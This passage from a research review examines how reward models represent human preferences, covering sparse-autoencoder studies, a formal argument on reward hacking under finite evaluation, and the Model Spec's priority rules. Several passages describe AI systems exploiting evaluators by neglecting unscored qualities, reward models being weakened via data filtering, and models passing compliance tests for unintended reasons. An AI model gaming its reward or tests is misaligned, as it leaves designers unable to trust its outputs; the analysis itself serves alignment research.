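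The training objective can cause conflict even with perfect data and unlimited capacity. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) trains language models with two rewards. One stands in for helpfulness and rises with word count up to 150 words, while the other rewards conciseness. No network can maximise both, however well it separates them internally. HH-RLHF has a milder version of this problem, since the helpfulness and harmlessness standards may favour different answers but are combined in a single score.

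Giving each objective its own score can reduce this interference. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, a method that splits the reward into quality and length parts and discards the length part before training the chatbot. But objectives with separate scores can still share features, as the overlapping attribute heads did.

To distinguish these causes, an experimenter could train reward models of several sizes, with one score or two, on both the original data and balanced data in which the attributes vary independently. The single-attribute edits described above would measure how far the directions overlap in each model. If balanced data reduced the overlap at every size, the correlations in the original data would be the main cause. If the overlap persisted in small models but disappeared in large ones, capacity would be a better explanation.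 If it disappeared only with two scores, the objective would be a better explanation. The causes may also interact. A small network loses little by overlapping correctness and length if they nearly always occur together, so balanced data might separate them only in a network with spare capacity.

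## Sparse autoencoder features behind preference scores

Attribute heads can only measure qualities that someone has already named and rated. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid this limit by learning a dictionary of features from the activations, which researchers can then search for features that raise or lower a preference score. They usually find dozens or hundreds. That number alone is weak evidence that preference is a bundle of features, because an SAE would return many features even from a network with a single axis of quality.

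In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to use SAEs to study language models tuned on feedback. In their simplest task, a text's reward was based on the sum of human sentiment ratings of its words. They trained SAEs on the five layers that tuning had changed most, trained probes on the SAE output to predict the feedback, and checked whether the probes relied on the features that GPT-4 had labeled as relevant.

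In 2024, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied SAEs to a reward model with 7 billion parameters and looked for the features that most raised or lowered its reward. One reader found the features "very superficial", citing a penalty on web addresses. The reward model may be at fault rather than the method, since a reward model can learn to penalise web addresses even if people don't mind them.

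### A reward model built from features

Zhang and colleagues built SAE features into the reward model, in a design they call SARM. They first trained an SAE on hidden states from a layer halfway through a Llama 3 model, using about a billion tokens of web text. They kept only the state at the last token of each sentence because they wanted features that describe a whole passage rather than individual words.

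They then discard the layers above the SAE and attach its encoder, the part that turns a hidden state into feature strengths. They freeze the encoder and add a head with one weight per feature, so the score for a prompt x and reply y is

r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

where M is the size of the dictionary and z_i is the strength of feature i at the last token of the reply. At most 192 of the strengths are non-zero at a time, so it is possible to list every feature that contributed to a given score. Finally, they train the head and the layers below the encoder on 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

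The version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2 using only about half of that model's layers. Skywork-Llama-8B, a full-size scalar reward model, scored 71.8, and ArmoRM scored 66.5. So a reward model can compute its score from sparse features without losing accuracy.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. They take this as evidence that the SAE's features help, which is probably right. But if guessing scores roughly 25, the random layer kept about 89% of the improvement over guessing. Nearly half of the drop came from one of the benchmark's six parts, which tests how models handle equally good answers, and the random layer did slightly better on maths. A comparison with an ordinary readout at the same halfway layer, trained on the same pairs, would be more useful because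 it would show whether sparse features improve the score or just don't lower it.

### What the features respond to

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the features from passages that activate them. The table lists the ten that they present as examples.

| Feature | Weight in the score (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| General advice | +7.63 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
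| Guidance and support | +3.60 |
| Numerical calculations and problem-solving | +3.51 |
| Instructions for illegal actions | −5.46 |
| Violence and crime | −5.76 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |
| Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 |

The signs are what we would hope for, but Zhang and colleagues chose these examples and don't report how often the signs make sense across the whole dictionary. A feature's contribution to the score also depends on how strongly the feature is active, not just on its weight.

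The example passages don't always fit the feature names. The same sentence about reusable code appears as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice", and one of the passages for "ethical considerations" only offers to answer more questions. The table's five negative features all concern crime, harm or offensive language, which many people would consider one or two objections.

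To test whether they could control the reward model's preferences, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most associated with safe replies in one benchmark and multiplied its weight by a constant. On a different benchmark, RewardBench 2, this raised the scores of good replies to safety prompts and barely changed the distribution of all other scores. Multiplying the weight w_i by c changes a reply's score by (c − 1)w_i z_i, where z_i is the feature's activation, so it affects only replies that activate the feature. The result therefore means this feature is active mainly on good replies to safety prompts, which would be useful to a developer who wants a stricter reward model. But the comparison group combined bad replies to safety prompts with replies on every other subject, so a shift among the bad replies could be hard to see.

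### How training can change the features

Preference training changes the layers below SARM's encoder, so the encoder receives different hidden states from the ones it learned to encode. The new loss doesn't reward keeping the features' old meanings, and a feature that responded to arithmetic in web text could come to respond to anything that predicts preference. Because Zhang and colleagues labeled the features after this training, the labels describe the finished reward model and aren't evidence that the original language model had the same features.

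The lower layers could even compute a single verdict and spread it over many features. Suppose training adds qv to the hidden state, where q is an overall judgment of the reply and v is a fixed direction. The strength of each active feature i then changes by q(e_i·v), where e_i is that feature's row in the encoder. If the same features stay active, the score changes by

q × [sum of w_i(e_i·v) over the active features]

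SARM would report up to 192 separate contributions even though one number, q, had changed them all.

Accuracy depends heavily on how much of the network comes before the encoder. In the 3-billion-parameter version, the RewardBench 2 score was 36.2 with the encoder at layer 7, 53.6 at layer 10, 62.5 at layer 14 and 64.2 at layer 21. This could be because the lower layers do much of the evaluation, or because a network needs more layers to compute good separate features. Freezing the lower layers and retraining only the head would show how much SARM depends on training those layers.

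### How much of the score the features recover

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by freezing the whole language model. It uses a publicly available SAE for Gemma-2-9B and counts how often each dictionary item is active on preferred and rejected replies. It keeps the 128 items most skewed towards preferred replies and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones, projects the hidden state onto those 256 directions, and trains a small network to turn the projections into a score. Using fewer items lowered accuracy, and using more helped little or not at all. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the network ranked correctly with different inputs.

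| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Projections onto the 256 chosen directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Strengths of the chosen SAE features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

The same network does almost as well with the 256 chosen directions as with the whole hidden state. But random directions score within three points of the chosen ones on every task, probably because hidden states vary mostly within a limited number of dimensions, and a few hundred projections of almost any kind preserve most of the information. The SAE therefore contributes much less than a reader might infer from the 94.4% figure.

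The last row is more relevant to the bundle view because the strengths are the SAE's estimate of which features are present, whereas a projection onto a dictionary direction also picks up every other feature that overlaps with it. The strengths did about as well as random directions, slightly worse on one task and slightly better on two.

These tasks are also narrow, since the preferred reply is usually just the safer or more truthful one. This probably explains why the accuracies are so much higher than the 61.5% Kirin's linear probe reached on HH-RLHF. It also means that 256 isn't an estimate of how many features human preference involves.

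Liu and colleagues argue that sparse directions generalise better than whole hidden states. They used each kind of reward model to filter training data for a chatbot, and the chatbot scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher with the sparse version. The safety tests had 1,000 pairs each, so gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

Neither project measures how much of an existing reward model's score its SAE features explain. To do that, we can split the hidden state into the SAE's reconstruction ĥ = Dz + b and the error h − ĥ. If d_i is the dictionary direction for feature i, the score becomes

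r = w·h = [sum of z_i(w·d_i)] + w·b + w·(h − ĥ)

The last term is the part of the score that the features miss. It can be large even when the reconstruction is good, because SAE training minimises the length of the error without regard to the readout w. Suppose a state has two independent coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and the SAE reproduces only the first. The SAE captures 99% of the variance, but if the readout uses only the second coordinate, the features explain none of the score.

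*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives some idea of how large this loss can be. One of its methods replaces the hidden states at a middle layer with their SAE reconstruction, leaving out 200 features. In one configuration, this lowered the RewardBench 2 accuracy of a Llama-based Skywork reward model from 87.0% to 81.4%, and that of a Qwen-based one from 83.0% to 59.6%. The Qwen model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 92.0% to 93.1%, but its accuracy on the benchmark's Focus section fell from 96.4% to 59.4%. The SAE was trained on HH-RLHF, so it may have learned to reconstruct little beyond what matters for safety. Some of the loss must also come from the 200 missing features.

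### Using features to clean preference data

An incomplete set of features can still help find bad training examples. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons related to safety, then trained an SAE on their hidden states. For each feature, they added up its strength over all chosen replies (h⁺) and all rejected replies (h⁻), and computed

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

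C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, and it prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. The features were ranked by the size of s, then GPT-4o rated the top ones from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the 32 that received a 5 were kept. The highest-ranked feature responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

Shi and colleagues then used these features to score each training pair by how much safer the chosen reply appeared than the rejected one. They removed the lowest-scoring 4% and trained new reward models on the rest. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions rose from 92.3% to 94.2% in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 94.9% to 96.5% in one with 3 billion. Removing a random 4% instead gave 93.0% and 94.3%. Shi and colleagues also show that someone could use the same ranking to weaken a reward model's safety judgments.

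Some of the improvement may be noise. In a repeat of the procedure on the smaller model, with an SAE trained only on general text, removing 4% of the pairs lowered accuracy to 90.3%, but removing 8% raised it to 93.5%. That swing of more than three points is larger than either reported gain. If the difference between the two SAEs is real, the text used to train an SAE affects which safety features it contains.

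The 32 features are those that passed a ranking by s and a rating by GPT-4o. A longer ranking or a lower cut-off would have given more features, so 32 isn't the number of considerations that affect how the reward model scores safety.

### Features behind flipped preferences

Reward models can also respond to features that have nothing to do with quality. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* used GPT-4o to reword both replies in pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly. The rewording focused on the words that most affected the score and stopped once the reward model preferred the other reply. This reversed the ranking in 41% of the HH-RLHF pairs that the Llama-based Skywork model had ranked correctly. The procedure searches for failures, so ordinary rewording would reverse far fewer.

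The team then trained a classifier to distinguish the original pairs from the flipped ones. It was 94.6% accurate with SAE features but only 50.9% with raw hidden states. They conclude that the flips come from a distinct set of unstable features that are entangled in the raw states.

However, the classifier compared original pairs with reworded ones, so it could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording instead of whatever caused the reward model's ranking to flip. When Claude reworded the replies, the same classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5%. Including reworded pairs that the reward model still ranked correctly would separate the effect of rewording from the effect of flipping.

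The comparison with raw states is also uneven because the team computed SAE features at each token before averaging them, but averaged the raw states directly. Suppose a coordinate is 1 at one token and −1 at the next. Its average is 0, the same as if it had been 0 at both, while a feature that keeps only the coordinate's positive values averages 0.5. An untrained encoder would preserve this information too, so it would be a better baseline than averaged raw states.

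The attempt to reverse the flips suggests that no small set of features causes them. In a third reward model, suppressing the 200 features that rewording had increased most restored the original preference in 35.4% of pairs, but suppressing 200 random features restored it in 34.8%. Suppressing random features probably worked this often because the search stopped right after each flip, which left many pairs nearly tied.

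The choice of features mattered more when the team had flipped preferences by adding stock phrases, such as a warning after the better reply and an endorsement after the worse one. Suppressing the selected features restored 50.4% of preferences, while suppressing random features restored 27.0%. Sensitivity to a fixed phrase therefore seems concentrated in fewer features than sensitivity to wording in general.

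### Style features and value features

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied whether preference training mainly changes how a language model presents its answers or how it handles matters such as honesty and harm. They froze Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and trained a small adapter for each that reads the hidden state at layer 12 and turns SAE features up or down. The training pairs came from a version of UltraFeedback in which a reward model, ArmoRM, labeled the preferences instead of people.

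A language model sorted the features into categories by their written descriptions. "Style" included punctuation, lists, headings and length, and "alignment" included ethics, honesty and safety. Ferrao and colleagues then cancelled the adapter's changes to one category at a time and measured the preference loss, where lower is better.

| Changes the adapter makes | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
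|---|---|---|
| None | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| All | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| All except alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| All except style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| All except both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

They conclude that preference optimisation relies disproportionately on style. This fits the smaller model, where cancelling the style changes removed 58% of the improvement and cancelling the alignment changes removed only 1%. Style also mattered more than alignment in the larger model, where the figures were 21% and 6%, but 55% of the improvement remained after cancelling both, so most of it came from features in neither category.

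The automatic category labels are rough, though. One of the researchers labelled 300 features of the larger model by hand and classed 67 as style, but the automatic classifier had labelled only 23 of those as style. Style could therefore contribute more than the table shows. The researcher also agreed with only 27 of the classifier's 51 alignment labels.

A bigger problem is that the adapted models no longer write well. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended replies, fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 76% to zero. The same model still solved 78% of the maths problems after ordinary fine-tuning for the same objective. The adapter must have lowered the loss differently from ordinary training, so ordinary training may not rely on style as much. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a new adapter that couldn't change style features,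 the win rate recovered only to 5.6%.

They also compared the adapter with a fixed steering vector, which they added at every token. This vector was the difference between the average states for chosen and rejected replies. The best version used SAE features to compute the difference and lowered the smaller model's loss from 6.99 to 5.39, which is 36% of the adapter's improvement. They conclude that a fixed vector can't express preferences that depend on context.

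This is good evidence that a model can't learn to write preferred replies just by shifting its state the same way at every token. But it doesn't rule out a single axis for judging finished replies. Improving the friendly Everest reply requires changing a number in one place and perhaps cutting a compliment in another, even if both changes raise the same overall score. A fairer test would use the direction that lowers the loss most and let its strength vary with the text.

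### Why finding many features is weak evidence

Feature strengths in an SAE are normally zero or positive, so even a single axis from bad to good needs at least two features, one for each end. An SAE with more features can split the axis further, for example into good maths answers and good advice. SARM's five features for crime, harm and offence may result from this kind of splitting.

Larger dictionaries don't seem to capture more of what matters for preference. When Zhang and colleagues increased the smaller SARM's dictionary from 8 to 32 times the length of the hidden state, its RewardBench 2 score stayed between 62.5 and 63.9. The score also stayed between 62.0 and 62.9 when they varied the number of active features from 48 to 240. The additional features probably divide the same information more finely. This would fit Movva and colleagues' finding that a small number of interpretable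 features account for most of the preference signal in human feedback.

Stable accuracy doesn't mean the features are stable. Marks and colleagues point out that an SAE's features are sensitive to its size, so finding similar features at two sizes makes it more likely that they are real. Zhang and colleagues didn't check whether the same features reappeared in their larger dictionaries.

The random seed, which sets the starting values for training, could matter in the same way. If warmth and length usually occur together in the training text, one run might learn a feature for each, while another learns "warm and long" and a separate feature for the exceptions. Both dictionaries could reconstruct the states well and predict preferences equally well, but researchers would draw different conclusions from them about what the reward model scores highly. They could test for this by training several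 SAEs on the same states with different seeds, matching each feature with the closest one in the other dictionaries, and keeping only those with similar directions and similar effects on the score.

None of SARM's ten published features has a name like "good response", but SARM could still have a feature for good replies in general. Such a feature would be active on many unrelated subjects, so GPT-4o would probably give it a vague name. The names "general advice" and "guidance and support" are vague, and several of the passages behind them are closing lines from helpful replies. However, the SAE learned its features from web text, which contains few chatbot replies, so it may not have learned one for their quality.

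A better way to search for a general feature would be to rank all SAE features, including those that are hard to name, by how well each predicts preferences on topics left out of the search. If one feature nearly matched the accuracy of the full score on every topic, that would be strong evidence for the one-direction view, especially since SAEs tend to split a concept into several features. If none did, a single quality direction might still exist but be split in this way. To find out how often that happens, researchers could build a small network with one known quality feature and count how many features an SAE returns.

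### Reading neurons instead

In autumn 2026, Cammarata and two researchers at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap, argued for returning to individual neurons because most now seem understandable without a learned dictionary. Neither argument is specifically about preference scores, but neurons would avoid some of the problems with SAEs. Neurons are part of the network, so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary size, and a second analysis can't return a different set.

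Because the final hidden state is a running sum, neurons also allow a split of the score with no reconstruction error. Apart from a final rescaling step in most models,

r = [sum of a_n(w·u_n)] + (contributions from attention and the token's initial vector)

where a_n is the activation of neuron n at the last token and u_n is the vector that it adds to the state when its activation is 1.

However, the number of neurons, like the number of dictionary items, isn't evidence about preference. Llama-3.1-8B would have 458,752 neurons regardless of the preferences it learned. The formula also misses indirect effects, because a neuron can influence the score through later neurons, or through attention if it is active at an earlier token. This may be one reason why Nadaf found that the parts of a reward model with the largest contributions weren't the ones whose replacement changed the score most.

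Researchers can trace how neurons connect, which could help show whether preference is one direction or a bundle of features. If neurons for factual errors, friendliness and length all feed into a few later neurons that respond to general quality, and the score depends mostly on those few, that would support the one-direction view. The support would be stronger if the model also used the same neurons to grade or revise replies. If errors, friendliness and length instead affected the score through separate neurons, preference would be better described as a bundle of features.

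## What each answer implies for specifying values

Value specification means telling a training process or a model what counts as good. Developers do this with preference labels, reward scores, explicit weights and written documents. Someone has to decide whether a curt, correct reply about Everest is better than a friendly, wrong one, regardless of how the network represents preference. The representation affects how developers can put that decision into the network, check it and correct it later.

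### If preference is one direction

If a model had a single direction for "better", developers would look for it and check that it ranks replies as people do on subjects left out of the search. They could then train the model to move along that direction, or monitor where its activations fall along it. They wouldn't have to list the relevant qualities in advance or decide how to weigh them. Corrections would also take little work, because fixing one vector would fix judgments about boiling points, condolences and computer code together.

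An error in that vector would spread just as widely. A direction that overweights warmth would do so in medical advice as well as in small talk. In a reward model like SARM, a wrong weight on one feature affects only the replies in which that feature is active.

Training can turn a small error into a large one. Developers over-optimise a reward model when they train a chatbot on its score beyond the point where higher scores mean better replies. For example, suppose people's real preference is

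value = correctness + warmth − ½ warmth²

and the replies in the comparison data all have a warmth between 0 and 1. More warmth is always better in that range, so a reward model might learn to score replies by correctness plus warmth. Raising warmth from 1 to 3 then adds two points to the score, but it changes warmth's contribution to the real value from +0.5 to −1.5. The reward model gets the effect of warmth right throughout its training data, and the chatbot still becomes cloying.

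A direction that is only tilted does less damage. If people's preference were linear, moving along a direction 30° away from the right one would still give 87% of the possible improvement, and moving further would keep helping. Over-optimisation requires something besides the tilt, such as a preference that levels off or a side effect that the score ignores. The length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution* had the side effect of making the chatbot less accurate.

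A developer who monitors only a model's preference direction could miss a change in how the model chooses, since Gemma-3-27B made nearly all its usual choices after Gilg and colleagues removed that direction. The direction also depends on the persona, so a high reading may reflect only the current persona's preferences.

### If preference is a bundle

If preference is a bundle of features, specifying values means choosing which features count and how much. The table shows two replies whose ranking depends on the weights for helpfulness and harmlessness.

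| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

If the weights add up to 1, B ranks above A once the weight on harmlessness passes 4/7, or about 0.57, even though the replies haven't changed.

Researchers with good directions for both features could work out from a reward model's activations and readout that it weights them 0.3 and 0.7, but not whether those weights are right. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues that a highly capable model's intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics but doesn't settle which trade-offs to make between values. Averaging annotators' choices doesn't settle this either, because annotators disagree and the average may suit none of them.

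The weights also depend on the scale used for each score. If a developer measured harmlessness from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, its weight would have to be divided by ten to keep the same trade-off. So "harmlessness counts for 70%" is incomplete until someone defines how much safer a reply must be to gain one point.

Some reasonable preferences don't correspond to any fixed weights. Suppose a third reply, C, scores 0.6 on both qualities. A beats C whenever the weight on harmlessness is 0.57 or less, and B beats C whenever it is higher, so C never comes first. But someone who judges replies by their weakest quality would choose C, and so would someone who wants the most helpful reply with a harmlessness of at least 0.5. Developers therefore have to choose the rule for combining features as well as the weights.

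Entanglement makes the weights hard to edit one at a time. In the earlier example, correctness lies along (1, 0), warmth along (0.6, 0.8) and length along (0, 1). The readout (1, 0.5) gives correctness and warmth a weight of 1 each, and length a weight of 0.5. A developer who wants to double the weight on correctness might add (1, 0) to the readout, but this also raises the weight on warmth to 1.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead leaves warmth at 1 but changes the weight on length from 0.5 to −0.25, so the reward model penalises long replies. Any edit to this readout that changes the weight on correctness also changes at least one of the other weights.

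### Does one score control only one quality?

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that a scalar evaluator controls only one dimension of quality. If they are right, this problem affects every scalar reward model, whether its score comes from one feature or many.

They start from a task with N qualities, of which the evaluator covers only K. The AI system divides a limited amount of effort among the qualities, with diminishing returns on each. It behaves as if quality i had the weight

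λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i if the evaluator covers it

(1 − λ)w_i if the evaluator doesn't cover it

where w_i is how much the designer values the quality and r_i is how much the evaluator rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the system follows the evaluator instead of the designer's own aims. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts less effort into the uncovered qualities than the designer would want.

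For example, suppose the designer values two qualities equally (w = 1 for both), the evaluator covers only the first (r₁ = 1), and λ is 0.5. The system's weights are then 1 and 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the system puts 80% of its effort into the first, although an even split would best serve the designer's values.

Wang and Huang argue that using one reward model to judge the whole output still means K = 1, because the model gives a single score, however complex it is internally. They say the system can then optimise only along the gradient of that score, which leaves every perpendicular direction in the space of qualities uncontrolled.

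This reply changes the meaning of K from the number of qualities the evaluator rewards, as in the proof, to the number of scores it outputs. A single score can depend on every quality. If the score in the example is the sum of both qualities, the system's weights become 1 and 1, and it divides its effort evenly, as the designer wants. By Wang and Huang's formulas, the distortion disappears whenever the score rewards every quality in proportion to its value to the designer.

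The argument therefore fails for some scalars that depend on every attribute, but not for all of them. The example relies on diminishing returns to effort, so neglecting either quality lowers the score. If each unit of effort always added one unit of quality, every split of effort would get the same score, and the system could ignore one quality without losing any reward. With reward weights of 1.01 and 1, it would score highest by putting all its effort into the first quality. A designer who wants some of both would then need a score that gives less credit for each further improvement in the same quality.

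A single score loses information, as Wang and Huang argue, but training uses many scores. Comparing scores for replies that differ in only one quality shows how much that quality counts.

Their proof still applies to any quality that doesn't affect the score. They expect such gaps to grow as AI systems get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, ten tools create at least 55 qualities to evaluate and 100 tools create 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. A score for the final result could reflect many interactions that nobody has listed, though probably not all of them.

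Wang and Huang also propose a "distortion index", the system's weight on a quality divided by the designer's. They claim that the system overinvests in any covered quality with an index above 1, but this isn't always true. Suppose the designer values three qualities equally, λ = 0.5, and the evaluator rewards the first at 1.2 and the second at 10 and ignores the third. The first quality has an index of 1.1 but gets only 4% of the effort instead of a third, because the second gets nearly all of it. The index is useful only for comparing qualities. Attribute directions in a reward model could help estimate how much each quality raises the score, but the designer's weights would have to come from people.

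### Stating the weights in plain language

One way to get weights from people is to show them the weights a model has inferred from their choices and let them correct mistakes. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a system that does this. A language model looks at many pairs of options and gives reasons for choosing each one, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. It also compares options on each dimension, and the system turns these comparisons into scores. For each named dimension, a linear fit then finds the direction in a text encoder's 4,096-dimensional space that best predicts the scores.

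Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the system on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films, with 20 choices per person. The ten named dimensions alone predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random directions are a weak baseline, since ten of them preserve little of what the encoder represents. Compared with the ten largest principal components, the named dimensions predicted choices better for dilemmas but only about as well for films, where their advantage was that they made the model easier to understand.

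About two thirds of the participants also gave feedback. After each choice, they saw three of the system's inferences about what they liked. Some could keep or delete each inference, while others could change its level on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The system then found the weights θ that minimise

(loss on the choices) + (ρ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ contains the weights implied by the feedback, ρ keeps the weights small, and μ sets how much the feedback counts relative to the choices. The table shows how much feedback changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with using the named dimensions alone.

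| Type of feedback | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete each inference | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change the level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

In all four cases, participants preferred the summaries that included their feedback, even for films with keep-or-delete feedback, where accuracy didn't improve. So people can endorse a description of their preferences that doesn't predict their choices any better. They may choose carelessly, or they may be wrong about what drives their choices, and the experiment doesn't show which. A developer would have to decide whether to trust what people choose or what they say they want.

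The method may be harder to apply to chatbot replies, which Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed without testing it on people. Their analysis produced 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure, clarity and emotional resonance. On average, the other 14 dimensions explained 46% of the variation in each one, compared with 10–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Someone who corrected the weight on clarity might therefore also need to adjust the weights on structure and conciseness. The 15 dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between replies, but much of that variation is probably in subject matter, so the figure doesn't measure how much of what people care about is covered.

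These corrections change a separate model of a person's choices, not the chatbot's own weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest applying the method to a language model's hidden states as a next step.

### Letting users choose a trade-off

A chatbot can also take the desired trade-off as an input. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, describe a user's preference by an angle θ. The chatbot should write the reply that maximises

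cos θ × (helpfulness score) + sin θ × (verbosity score)

This direction is in a two-dimensional space of attribute scores, not in activation space, so using it requires the attributes to be separated already. If the axes were helpfulness and harmlessness, equal weights would correspond to 45°, and reply B would overtake reply A at about 53°.

Training usually covers only a limited range of angles, so a chatbot may do badly when a user asks for an unusual trade-off. Mao and colleagues address this without retraining. The chatbot generates replies for several nearby angles, and a reward model picks the reply that scores highest at the user's angle. This method won up to 69% of comparisons with a baseline that generated the same number of replies at the user's exact angle.

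Their proof that this works assumes that nearby angles produce better replies on average, which is most of what they want to show. It also assumes that a small change in angle barely changes the scores. Their data support this second assumption for rotations of 5° and 10°, where the old and new scores correlate at 0.98–0.99, but they note that it can fail near a hard safety threshold. The method also depends on the reward model being reliable at every angle, including those its developers rarely tested.

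Developers would probably let users choose how long replies are, but not how much harm to accept. So they need another rule for deciding which trade-offs users can change.

### Written specifications

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, contains such a rule, called the chain of command. Every instruction and policy has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. No user or developer can override the safety rule against helping someone make a bomb. But the model should usually agree to roast a user who asks for it, because the request has a higher level than the default policy against abuse. Users can change the tone implicitly, for instance through how they write, but must ask explicitly for the model to depart from truthfulness or objectivity. Under this ordering, a friendly tone couldn't make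 up for the wrong temperature in the Everest reply.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to people's preferences.

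The five values aren't ranked. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, but its safety rules can still override what a user intends. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the values often conflict and that the chain of command is essentially unchanged. The chain of command's order therefore applies mainly to instructions and policies, and moving a policy within that order can matter as much as changing a weight. For example, the new version moved the principle on controlling side effects from the highest level to one that users can override, although Mowshowitz cites an AI model's opinion that this makes no practical difference.

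Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) puts more emphasis on explaining the company's intentions and the reasons for them. Mowshowitz contrasts its focus on character and virtue with OpenAI's focus on rules of action. Explaining the reasons for a value could help a model apply it to new situations but leaves more of the weighing to the model.

Ranking values by priority is also different from weighting them. Suppose harmlessness and helpfulness are each scored from 0 to 1, and harmlessness should always take priority when two replies differ in it by at least 0.01. A weighted sum would have to give harmlessness more than 100 times the weight of helpfulness, so helpfulness would hardly ever matter. Setting a minimum level of harmlessness is more practical, and a single score can include that minimum by subtracting a large penalty from the score of any reply below it. The result isn't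 a fixed weighted sum of the two qualities, though a network could compute "below the minimum" as a separate feature and give it a large negative weight.

An example in a written specification can show how to make a trade-off only if it contains one. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Model Spec for having answers that several considerations support. A reply with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 beats one with 0.5 and 0.4 under any positive weights, so comparing them gives no information about the weights. The choice between A and B is informative because it shows whether the weight on harmlessness should be above or below 0.57.

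### Checking whether a model follows the order

OpenAI measures compliance with the Model Spec from models' behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of the Spec as it stood before the October rewrite. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and scores of 6 and 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model, and the percentages don't weight failures by importance.

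A model can pass such a test for the wrong reason. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Interpretability could help find these cases before they cause problems.

In one of Guo and Wolfe's prompts, the developer tells the model to reply only with a single haiku, no matter what, and the user asks for three. The right response is one haiku. A model might write one because it gives developers priority over users, or because it follows whichever instruction comes first or sounds strictest. An experimenter could look for a direction that represents who gave an instruction, then swap the two messages' activations along that direction without changing their words or order. If the model now wrote three haikus, its choice would depend on who gave the instruction. If it still wrote one, it might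 be relying on the wording or representing the source of an instruction in several places.

Another experiment could distinguish a strict rule from a large weight. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, raising reply A's helpfulness from 0.9 to the maximum of 1 still leaves it behind reply B, by 0.58 to 0.64. From the choice alone, an observer couldn't tell whether the model was using these weights or a rule that excludes replies as harmful as A. But raising A's helpfulness brings it closer to winning only under the weighted sum. If researchers could find the quantity that determines the choice, they could vary A's helpfulness and see whether A's value moves closer to B's. If it did, a bigger benefit or a slightly less harmful request could make the model break the rule.

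Researchers would have to repeat these experiments with different personas and in long conversations, because both can change what a direction represents. Results from very strong steering would also be hard to interpret, because it could push the model into states that never occur in normal use and make it break a rule it otherwise follows.

Where the Model Spec leaves a conflict between values to judgment, it gives no priority order to check a model against. Researchers might find how much human agency a model gives up to prevent a given amount of harm, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether it wants that trade-off.
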